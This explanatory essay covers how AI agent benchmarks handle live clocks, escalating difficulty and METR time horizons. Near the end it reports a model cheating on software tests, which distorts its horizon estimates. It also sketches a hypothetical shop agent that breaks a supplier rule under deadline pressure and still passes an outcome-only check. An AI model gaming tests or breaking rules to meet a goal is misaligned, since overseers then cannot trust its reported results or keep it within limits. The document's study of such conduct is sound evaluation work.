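Live clocks are still uncommon in benchmarks. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen benchmarks, including its own, and lists only five in which the environment always keeps running while the model responds.

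### A loop that waits and a loop that doesn't

In the ordinary loop, the harness shows the agent the current state, waits for an action and passes it to the environment, which then moves forward one step. The real-time loop adds a time limit. When the limit runs out, the environment takes its step anyway, using the agent's action if there is one and a default action if there isn't. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) print the two loops side by side in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. The loops differ in two lines of code, one for the limit and one for the default. If the limit is long enough for the agent to always finish in time, the two loops behave the same way.

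The default action when an agent gives no instruction affects how harsh the test is. In Wen and colleagues' version of Snake, the snake keeps moving in the same direction, possibly into a wall, so a slow model can die. In their cooking game, the cook stands still and only loses time.

### How a safe turn became a collision

Pan and colleagues measure delay in two ways. If the agent receives an observation at time t₀, its response arrives at t₁ and the action takes effect at t₂, then:

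response latency = t₁ − t₀

action age = t₂ − t₀

The two differ when a finished response has to wait until the environment next accepts an action. In one of their Snake games, the snake moves once per tick, every 667 milliseconds. At tick 201, the agent chose to turn left, which was safe from the snake's square at the time. The response took 824 milliseconds, so tick 202 passed before it was ready, and the snake, still following its previous instruction, moved one square down. The left turn took effect at tick 203, from the wrong square, and the snake hit a decoy that ends the game.

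If the observation coincided with tick 201, the response latency was 824 milliseconds, but the action age was two full ticks, or 1,334 milliseconds. In that case, a response of 650 milliseconds would have saved the snake, while one of 1,300 milliseconds would have done no more harm than the actual 824. Small differences in speed can matter a great deal, but only when they change the tick at which the action takes effect.

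An agent can allow for its response delay if it knows about the delay and the harness lets it plan actions ahead. In the Snake game, the agent receives information about its delay and can order a turn for a later tick. In Bird, where the player flies a bird through gaps between pipes, the agent picks one of eight complete flapping schedules, which the bird follows until the agent's next response. A slow agent can do more with a schedule than with single flaps, so the interface also affects the time pressure.

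### Three ways to charge for thinking

The most direct live clock is wall-clock time, where the environment advances one second for each second the agent computes. The result then reflects the service a customer would get, including the provider's hardware, the network and that day's server load. Latency can also vary a lot between responses. In Pan and colleagues' obstacle game Temple, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had a median latency of 5.43 seconds, but one response in twenty took about 50 seconds or longer.

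When a test runs in real time, the simulator has to keep up too. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on multiplayer shooting games, stress-tests its own environment on one powerful desktop computer. The computer had to complete 90% of updates within 40 milliseconds. It could do this with 16 agents, the most tested, when they received data about the state of the game, but with only 8 when it also had to produce images with depth information. A tester who adds more agents than the machine can handle may unintentionally slow down the game.

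A second kind of clock uses simulated time and includes the time the agent spends generating. The harness pauses the environment while the model responds, then advances it by the time the response took. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) uses this method to keep server outages and rate limits from spoiling a run. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) instead advances the clock by the model's median latency for every decision. This makes runs steadier, but it removes the slow responses that users would experience. For the DeepSeek model in the Temple example, the clock would advance by the median of 5.43 seconds even when a response took 50.

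The third kind counts tokens as time:

time = number of tokens × time per token

Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's own service. If the environment takes a step every 8,000 tokens, each step lasts 8,000 × 0.047 = 376 seconds, a little over six minutes. Suppose an agent generates 20,000 tokens before it chooses a move. The environment steps at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens with the default action, and the agent's move takes effect at the third step, at 24,000. A server twice as fast would generate the same 20,000 tokens in under eight minutes. With six-minute steps on a wall clock, the agent's move would then take effect at the second step, whereas with the token clock it would still take effect at the third.

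That makes token time fair across different hardware, but not necessarily across different models. A small model usually generates a token faster than a large one, yet token time counts the same duration per token for both. Models also divide text into tokens differently. For these reasons, Wen and colleagues use the method to compare ways of building an agent around one family of models, and they warn against using it to compare different models. The method doesn't work for services that don't report token counts.

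Token counts track real time closely over a whole run. In a linear fit by Wen and colleagues, total tokens explained 99.86% of the variation in total running time. But slow and fast responses average out in a total, and a single slow response can end a game of Snake.

### Planning, reacting and doing both

Wen and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym from three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, apples vanish after a short time. In Overcooked, the agent prepares soup with a partner controlled by a partly random program. At the four levels of time pressure, the environment takes a step every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. Each setting has 32 runs, which combine eight game seeds with four seeds for the model's random choices. Scores range from 0 to 1.

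They compared three designs. A reactive agent, based on DeepSeek V3, chose one move per step and stayed within the token limit. A planning agent, based on DeepSeek R1, reasoned for as long as it needed and then produced a sequence of moves. The third design, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. One thread planned without interruption. Towards the end of each step, the other read the latest observation and the unfinished plan, then chose a move.

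As the time per step shrank from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, and AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent scored roughly the same at every level of time pressure because it always answered in time, but it did poorly on harder games. With 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy level to 0.15 on the hard one, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

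One Snake game illustrates both weaknesses. The reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent worked out that this apple led into a trap, but it was still reasoning about the board from two steps earlier, and its snake hit a wall. AgileThinker's fast thread used the half-finished reasoning to head for a safer apple.

Cutting the planner off at the limit did not help. Reasoning that is useful after 10,000 tokens may be no use if it stops at 4,000. The truncated responses usually contained no valid move, so the planner scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent.

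Even the highest time pressure in these experiments is mild by human standards, because each move in Snake allows 4,000 tokens, or about three minutes at the measured rate. AgileThinker also has an advantage in computing power, since two models generate at once for part of each step. It still kept its lead in a wall-clock test with six-minute steps, scoring 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, compared with 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00 for the planning agent.

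### The same games, paused and live

Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench uses much faster games and a wall clock. It has 180 tasks, 30 for each of six types of game, and reserves ten of each type for the final test. The agent receives a text description of the game and a list of legal actions, and each action stays in force until the next one arrives. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target for each game.

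The main comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol, which took 19 seconds per response on average, and Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which assigns probabilities to a given list of options instead of reasoning in text. Both models played the same test tasks with the game paused during each response and with it running.

| Game | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
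|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Mean | 43.85 | 1.51 | 28.31 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1 Sol led in five of the six games when they were paused but trailed in all six when they were live. A buyer who saw only the paused scores would choose the wrong model for live play.

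When the game runs live, GPT-6.1 Sol acts on observations that are many seconds old and makes far fewer decisions. At 19 seconds per response, it can make about three in a minute of play, compared with roughly 115 for Jev. Pausing the game removes both handicaps, so the gap between paused and live scores doesn't show how much each one matters.

Speed alone did not produce high scores either. Open-Jev-2B, a small decision model, responded in 0.41 seconds on average and scored 1.65, hardly more than GPT-6.1 Sol. The best of the thirteen models scored only 16.62. Pan and colleagues raised Jev's live average to 24.19 by having GPT-6.1 Sol write instructions for it between attempts. The instructions gave Jev more information before a run without changing how fast it responded during one.

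Running the games faster lowered Jev's average further, to 10.9 at 1.5 times normal speed and 6.6 at double speed. The score in Bird hardly fell at first, perhaps because of the prepared flapping schedules. But in Snake, Jev's score fell from 14.98 to 2.47 at 1.5 times normal speed, even though its median response time of 0.33 seconds would still have fit within the shorter tick. Median latency is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will do at a new speed.

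*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from the similarly named RealtimeBench, uses 20 game tasks and 30 web tasks, such as winning an online auction before it closes. The agent receives a screenshot every simulated second. The paper tests six models on a paused clock, a wall clock and a token clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens, so a 320-token response takes effect five seconds after the observation on any hardware.

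With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%. On the token clock, where server speed plays no part, both models lost more than half their successes because their reasoning used up the simulated time.

More reasoning improved all six models when the clock was paused. Under the token clock, it lowered Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Testers therefore need to try several effort settings for each model and report which one they used, because less thinking isn't always better under time pressure.

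### Reacting, meeting a deadline and waiting

Snake and Mario mainly test how quickly an agent reacts to a change. Many jobs with a time limit don't require fast reactions. An agent that has until five o'clock to place the shop's tea order can spend twenty minutes on it if it starts early enough and stops in time. In a board game that Tang and colleagues used, each move had a ten-second limit, so an agent could take nine seconds to respond, which would be far too slow in Mario. Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking the coordinates of its move and answered after 12.52 seconds.

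People and agents were good at different kinds of task. When Tang and colleagues had 27 people attempt their tasks, the participants succeeded in 72.0% of attempts at the games, against 31.7% for the best agent. On the web tasks, they succeeded in only 7.3%, against 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to read and understand unfamiliar rules. That is plausible, but 7.3% is strangely low for tasks they designed to be feasible for people, and it may partly reflect instructions that nobody could read in the time allowed.

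Gaia2 tests whether agents can meet deadlines in everyday office work. Froger and colleagues built a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Emails and other events arrive whether or not the agent is busy. A program checks that the agent's changes are correct and made within set time windows. In one of the Time scenarios, the user asks the agent to message colleagues about who should order a taxi, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

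Scores on these scenarios were very low. The highest among the models tested was 8.5%, for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking. GPT-5 did worse the more it reasoned, solving 5.2% of the scenarios with minimal reasoning effort, 2.3% with low effort and none with high effort. On scenarios that tested the ability to carry out long sequences of actions, its score rose with effort, from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%.

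Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time scenarios with the simulator treating generation as instantaneous. GPT-5 with high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore handle about a third of the scenarios, but was too slow to do so when its thinking time counted. Some of its remaining failures may be due to the harness, which could carry out only one action at a time, although some scenarios call for simultaneous actions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current ones.

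Other tasks consist mostly of waiting. An agent may have to watch for a delivery, a reply or a free appointment, and it should use few resources until the event comes and then act promptly. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests this on simulated websites that change according to a script. A script suits this test because the agent's job is to notice events rather than cause them. The benchmark measures whether the agent completes the task, how quickly it reacts and how many resources it uses.

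An agent that checks more often reacts sooner but costs more to run. The App Store agent's five-minute checks at first cost $35 an hour, or nearly $3 each, and would have caught a reply after two and a half minutes on average. At the same price per check, checking every half hour would have cost about $6 an hour, with an average delay of 15 minutes, which makes no difference to a review lasting ten days. For concert tickets that sell out in five minutes, the half-hourly agent would usually be too late. *SentinelBench* usefully measures both reaction time and cost, since a single score for "monitoring" would hide this tradeoff.

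An agent can also check often and still fail to notice what has changed. In one of Tang and colleagues' web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for cancelled boat trips. It closed them correctly, but an update after 100 seconds reopened one. Six seconds later, the model received a screenshot that showed the trip as available again. It waited ten seconds and moved on to other work without closing the trip again, a mistake that would have made a faster model fail too.

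### What training under a live clock changes

Developers mostly train agents in environments that wait while the agent thinks, which may explain some of these results. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in games that keep running while it thinks. They used Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game, and measured time in tokens.

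Their method has three parts. First, the model trains with the clock running, so it loses reward when it thinks for too long. Second, the harness inserts each new observation into the model's reasoning as soon as the environment changes. An agent planning to step into an empty lane can then see a car arrive and change its plan before it acts. Third, the time pressure rises gradually from a starting allowance of 1,600 tokens per step. When the target is 50 tokens, the allowance shrinks by about a fifth every 40 training steps.

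On the Snake tasks used in training, with 50 tokens per step, ordinary training gave a score of 0.02 out of 1. Practice with the clock running raised it to 0.55, the inserted observations to 0.60 and the gradual schedule to 0.85. On a Snake task the model had not practised, the scores were 0.01, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.60. Most of the gain on the new task at this speed came from practising with the clock running, not from the inserted observations or the gradual schedule.

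Schneider and colleagues also counted how runs ended on an unfamiliar Frogger task, separating failures in which the agent made a bad move from those in which something hit it before it moved.

| Training | Tokens per step | Won | Bad move | No move in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World waits | 400 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| World waits | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
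| Fixed limit on reasoning | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Live clock, all three parts | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Live clock, all three parts | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The model with a fixed reasoning limit always moved in time, but at 50 tokens per step it mostly moved badly. Schneider and colleagues call these bad moves logic errors, which is slightly misleading because time pressure caused most of them. When the model had 400 tokens, the same training method produced such errors in only 2.8% of runs. A tester who sees an agent make a bad move under time pressure should give it more time before concluding that it doesn't understand the game.

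AgileThinker averaged only 18% on the unfamiliar tasks in this study. That doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' results, because this study used a much smaller model and steps of 50 to 400 tokens instead of 4,000 to 32,000. Both studies use the phrase "high time pressure", but for step lengths that differ by a factor of 80.

This kind of training needs an environment whose speed the developer can set, which is easy in a game but usually impossible in the physical world. Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in simple grid games, so it is unclear whether a large model would learn the same lesson for office work. Still, the results suggest that an agent's poor timing may be a gap in its training that developers can fix.

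### Poor judgement or slow serving

A low score under a live clock has several possible causes. The model may choose badly even with unlimited time, it may reason for too long, or the provider's servers may be slow. Running the same tasks on several clocks helps separate these causes. If the score stays low with the clock paused, speed isn't the main problem. If it is high on the paused clock and low on the token clock, the model uses more tokens than the situation allows. If it falls only on the wall clock, the likely cause is slow servers, though long reasoning could also be the cause if the token clock's rate is generous.

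Tang and colleagues' results depend on that rate. With low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64, and 62% when generating tokens took no time on the clock. No single rate is correct, so a tester should either use the speed of the intended service or report results for several rates.

The choice of clock can also change the ranking. Two models made for live conversation, GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, came third and joint fourth of six on the wall clock at high reasoning effort, but fifth and sixth on the token clock. On the wall clock, their speed had apparently made up for weaker decisions. Users benefit from that speed, so the wall-clock ranking is the better guide for them. The token-clock ranking is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which model makes better decisions per token.

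No clock fully separates judgement from speed, because deciding when to stop thinking also takes judgement. Tang and colleagues had a judge model assign a main cause to each of 2,326 failed runs on the wall clock. It attributed 19.0% to reasoning that didn't fit the available time, 13.0% to misjudging whether to act or wait, and 9.0% to missing a change in the environment. Most of the rest were incomplete runs or ordinary mistakes, such as errors in operating the interface. The three models without adjustable reasoning effort almost never thought for too long, but misjudging whether to act accounted for about twice the share of their failures as it did for the other models.

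GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 1.51 therefore applies to the model at one effort setting, on one service in October 2026, in games running at particular speeds. It did well when the same games were paused, so faster servers or shorter reasoning could raise that score considerably. Open-Jev-2B scored about the same but already responded in 0.41 seconds, so it would probably need to make better decisions to score higher.

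## Raising the difficulty until the agent fails

Testers can make a game harder by running it faster, adding steps or misleading options, or making its customers fussier, and they can keep raising the difficulty until the agent fails. The rule for how a test gets harder is called its escalation schedule. At a single level of difficulty, all the agents may succeed or all may fail, and the tester learns little about how they differ. With an escalation schedule, the tester can find the level at which each agent starts to fail.

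Difficulty can rise from one run to the next or within a run. To raise it between runs, the tester gives the agent increasingly difficult separate tasks, such as shop orders for three, thirty and three hundred products, and resets the shop after each. To raise it within a run, the tester has the agent keep running the same shop while customers expect more every month. Resetting the shop prevents a mistake in one order from affecting the next. Without resets, a failure in December may result from a bad purchase in March.

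Within a run, difficulty can increase with time or with the agent's success. If customers become fussier every month however well the agent does, all agents face equally fussy customers in any given month. CEO-Bench partly ties difficulty to success, because its competitor raises customers' expectations when the agent improves its product. Stronger agents then face a harder market, which may bring the final scores closer together. EconSafeBench, which tests whether agents break rules under pressure, raises the agent's performance targets instead.

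### Longer tasks and harder choices

A task's length should not depend on which agent attempts it, so *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines length as the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need to finish. An agent that clicks a broken button fifty times can still have failed at a short task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from the first search to the checkout.

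The HORIZON benchmark has over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It lengthens tasks in two ways. A depth extension inserts necessary steps into a task, such as extra permission checks before changing a file. A breadth extension joins independent tasks, such as stacking some cubes and then lining up some spheres. It is debatable whether a breadth extension makes a task longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Joined tasks are harder mainly if the agent has to stop one from disturbing another, for instance by checking that the cubes are still standing.

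Wang and colleagues plotted the success of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 against the number of extensions, with three runs per point. Success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases. Even small extensions made the robot tasks much harder.

If the risk of error were the same at every step, the success rate would fall from the start instead of staying level and then dropping sharply. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 77% of five-step tasks, 60% of ten-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. The sharp drop suggests that later steps are riskier than early ones. But part of the drop may come from plotting success against the number of extensions, since a single extension can add several actions.

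HORIZON's task sets are nested, so each level includes the tasks of the level below plus some longer ones. This keeps the kind of task the same, but it can hide how badly an agent does on the new tasks. If an agent solves 80% of twenty old tasks and 20% of twenty new ones, its score for the whole set is 50%. Once success had collapsed at the highest levels, the gap between the two models narrowed in three of the four areas, so those levels are little help in judging which model is better.

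Wang and colleagues had a judge model read the logs of failed runs and assign each run one or more causes from a list of seven, including misreading the instructions, planning badly, building on an earlier error, and forgetting a rule that is still in the agent's context (the text the model can currently see). On 40 failed runs, two experts' labels had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.84 against one expert, which shows only that it labelled runs much as that person did, so it isn't evidence that the judge is more reliable than the experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks and that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them, which is a bold forecast to base on models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation.

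The steps HORIZON adds may also be harder, so its results mix length with difficulty. *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) is designed to control the two separately. In one of its tasks, the agent fills the blank periods in a partly completed timetable of five days with seven periods each. Each blank has 25 candidate courses, only one of which is right. Most of the wrong ones break a rule for that period, such as a maximum price. Others, called decoys, satisfy the rules for the period but make it impossible to satisfy a rule for the whole timetable, such as a limit on total cost. Adding blanks makes the task longer, and adding decoys makes it harder.

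Both controls worked in Yang and colleagues' checks. Without decoys, the number of steps the agents took grew roughly in line with the number of blanks. With 15 blanks, scores fell as the number of decoys rose from 0 to 25. But the controls are not fully independent, because adding blanks also lowers scores. All the blanks share the same overall rules, so each choice restricts the others. The main test has only one timetable or similar plan for each combination of blanks and decoys in each of six subject areas, so the score for any one combination is based on six tasks.

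The results also support Wang and colleagues' way of defining length. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, averaged 283.5 steps per task and scored 0.6%, while the 27B version averaged 175.4 steps and scored 74.7%. Ranking tasks by the steps an agent actually took would have made the same tasks look longer for the weaker model.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it uses an estimate. An agent then attempts each task several times. METR (2026) explains in a review of its own statistics how it fits a curve to the results, which amounts to:

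chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers METR fits for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a chance of 80% gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A time horizon of five hours describes how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The method also works only if the time a task takes people predicts an agent's success reasonably well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

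The two horizons together give some information about how agents fail. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR (2026) reports in its comparison with a newer set. Suppose failure were equally likely in every minute of human task time. The chance of success would then halve every 289 minutes:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / 289)

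If the risk were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 × 289, or about 93 minutes, since 0.5^0.32 is about 0.8. METR's figure was 27 minutes. The table compares the constant-risk curve with a curve of METR's type that passes through both of METR's horizons and has a slope of about 0.58.

| Human time for the task | Success if every minute is equally risky | Success on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
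| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

GPT-5 shows the same pattern as Opus 4.5. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, tdo (2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the risk of failure were constant over time, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes.

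So the agents fail more short tasks than a constant risk would predict and, according to the fitted curves, succeed at more long ones. The most likely reason is that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for agents. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. In this range, the kind of task seems to matter more than an extra half hour of length.

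Some of the gap between 27 and 93 minutes is probably statistical, though. Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that generally lowered 80% horizons. Errors in the estimated task lengths lower them too. The fitted curve is also very sensitive to occasional failures on trivial tasks, where it predicts near-certain success. To test this, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. With a constant risk of failure, a 50% horizon of 9 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly three hours, so even this change didn't close the gap.

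METR also tried other curves, including a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to rise or fall with task length. Several predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The 50% horizon is therefore not a reliable basis for calculating how long a task an agent can complete with 80% reliability.

Success on real work also falls more slowly with task length than it would if the risk of failure were the same at every moment. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant risk, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the expected rate on the longer tasks would be about 21%. However, the longer tasks may have been of an easier kind. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks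 that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

METR's slow decline is compatible with HORIZON's sharp drop because the two tests compare different things. METR compares separate tasks that take people different amounts of time, and some of the long ones suit agents well. In HORIZON, Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks of a given kind. A company that wants to give its agent a longer version of a job it already does therefore has reason to worry about HORIZON's result, even if METR's curve looks reassuring.

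### Where the ladder ends

To find the difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time, a tester needs both easier and harder tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

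METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 task set. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. Above that, the horizon depends on extending a curve fitted mostly to shorter tasks. The human times are also less reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 hours might well take 5.

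A handful of tasks can therefore change the result considerably. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because these included a few optimisation problems on which it had scored highly. The same thing happened with shorter tasks in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but the forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of those lasting two to four hours. The treatment of cheating can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how cheating was treated.

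METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but timing people on them is expensive, so the uncertainty about human times may well grow. Open-ended tasks are also harder to put in order of difficulty. If two people were asked to design a useful evaluation, one might take a day and the other a month, and the slower one might produce the better test.

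### Runs that end before the agent fails

When difficulty rises within a run, it is natural to record how far the agent got. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a simulated computer network (2026) with 32 steps. A tester can report the average number of steps an agent completed or the share of runs in which it completed them all. Ten invented runs of 32 steps show how the two measures can differ.

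| Number of runs | Steps completed | Why the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | The agent failed |
| 2 | 10 | The token budget ran out |
| 3 | 14 | The agent failed |
| 3 | 32 | The agent finished |

One agent averages 16.8 of 32 steps and has a completion rate of 30%. A second agent that always fails after 17 steps has a slightly higher average but a completion rate of zero, so it is much less capable of carrying out the whole exercise alone. The average is more useful when no agent finishes, because every completion rate is then zero and doesn't show progress. But the average counts all steps equally. An average of 16 out of 32 doesn't mean that the agent can do half the work, because step 15, for example, might be harder than all the others together.

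A survival curve gives more detail by showing the share of runs that got past each step. In the example, the curve would be mostly flat but fall at steps 6 and 15, so the tester would know to check those steps in the logs.

Nobody knows how far the agent would have got in the two runs that ran out of tokens. Counting them as failures at step 11 would treat the tester's token limit as the agent's failure, while leaving them out would ignore the ten steps they completed. Statisticians call such runs censored, and the standard Kaplan-Meier method counts each run for as long as it lasted. Eight of the ten runs (80%) passed step 6, and three of the six that reached step 15 (50%) passed it. Multiplying these two rates gives an estimated completion rate of 40% with an unlimited token budget.

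That estimate assumes the two stopped runs would have gone like the others, which is often wrong. An agent may use up its tokens because it is stuck, in which case both runs would probably have failed and 30% is the better figure. If both would have finished the task, the figure would be 50%. With so few runs, a tester should report this range and state the token budget.

A run can also end early because the agent succeeds. The three runs that finished all 32 steps never reached a step the agent couldn't do, so they give only a lower bound on its ability, much like METR's results above 16 hours. The CEO-Bench runs that avoided bankruptcy ended only because the simulation stopped, and the companies with no customers left would presumably have gone bankrupt later.

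### What a late failure means

Suppose customers in the invented shop become fussier every month and the business fails in October. October's customers may be too demanding for the agent, but the agent's previous nine months in the shop can also affect the result in at least three ways.

One is that earlier mistakes carry over, so an agent can fail a later step even if that step isn't hard. The shop may have entered October short of cash because of a bad order in May. Wang and colleagues give the example of a database agent that forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table, which makes every later calculation based on that table wrong.

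Agents may also fail because the context fills up. Old messages may drop out of it, or the agent may stop paying attention to an instruction that is still there. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a shopping agent filters for new goods as instructed but, many pages later, puts a refurbished item in the basket. A full context is not always the cause, though, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling in Vending-Bench long after its context had filled up.

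The agent may also learn during the run. By October it may know which supplier delivers late and which products sell on Saturdays, so it copes with customers who would have ruined it in January. Learning makes a rise in difficulty look smaller than it is, while old mistakes and a crowded context make it look larger. A steady success rate could mean that the difficulty never really rose, or that learning made up for it.

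Starting some runs at a later stage can help separate these effects. The tester restores a saved copy of the shop as it stood on 1 October and gives it to an agent with no history. Suppose the agent gets through October in eight of ten such runs, but in only three of the ten runs that reach October from January. Then October itself is not too hard, and the failures come from what the agent carries over from earlier months. To narrow down the cause, the tester can run the agent with the healthy shop and the long history from an earlier run, and then with the run-down shop and no history. If it does badly only with the run-down shop, carried-over mistakes are the more likely cause. If agents that start in October do worse than those that started in January, the January agents may have learned from the earlier months.

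If agents that start in October with a saved shop perform differently from agents that have run since January, there can be more than one explanation, because the comparison is rarely fair. The runs that reach October from January have survived nine months, so the worst runs are already excluded. A shop saved from one of the surviving runs may also be in better condition than most agents could have achieved. And an agent that takes over a shop it didn't build has to work out what is going on. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Keeping track of those attempts is part of the task, and clearing the history removes that part.

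The tester can also vary the order of events. If the shop has to deal with a late delivery, a price war, a broken freezer and a new competitor, each can come first in a quarter of the runs, second in another quarter and so on. If the price war ruins 20% of the shops when it comes first and 50% when it comes last, its position matters as well as its difficulty. If the tester only rotates the four events, the price war still directly follows the late delivery in three of the four orders. Using more orders solves this but requires more runs.

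Changing the order works for independent events, such as the tasks joined in HORIZON's breadth extensions, but not for a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Reordering also disrupts the escalation, since the hardest event may come first. A sensible compromise is to measure the events in varied orders, use the results to rank them by difficulty, and then run them from easiest to hardest. A late failure in that final version is still ambiguous, but the tester knows how often the agent handles the same event when nothing has gone wrong beforehand.

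## Whether pressure makes agents break rules

Developers give agents both goals and rules, and a deadline or a shortage can make them conflict. In these tests, pressure means a feature of the scenario that makes breaking a rule more rewarding, not something a model feels. Suppose the agent in the invented shop may buy only from approved suppliers. One morning the approved bakery is slow to answer, and a bakery that isn't on the list offers delivery within the hour. The pressure comes from the owner's message that the shop's largest customer will leave if there is no bread by noon.

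The agent may then do the job worse, for example by forgetting the soap or ordering too late, much as slow agents crash in live games. Or it may get the job done by breaking the rule and buying from the unlisted bakery. The bread would be on the shelves by noon, so the run would pass a test that checks only the shelves. Testers who want to know about conduct have to record rule-breaking separately from success.

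### The same task with and without pressure

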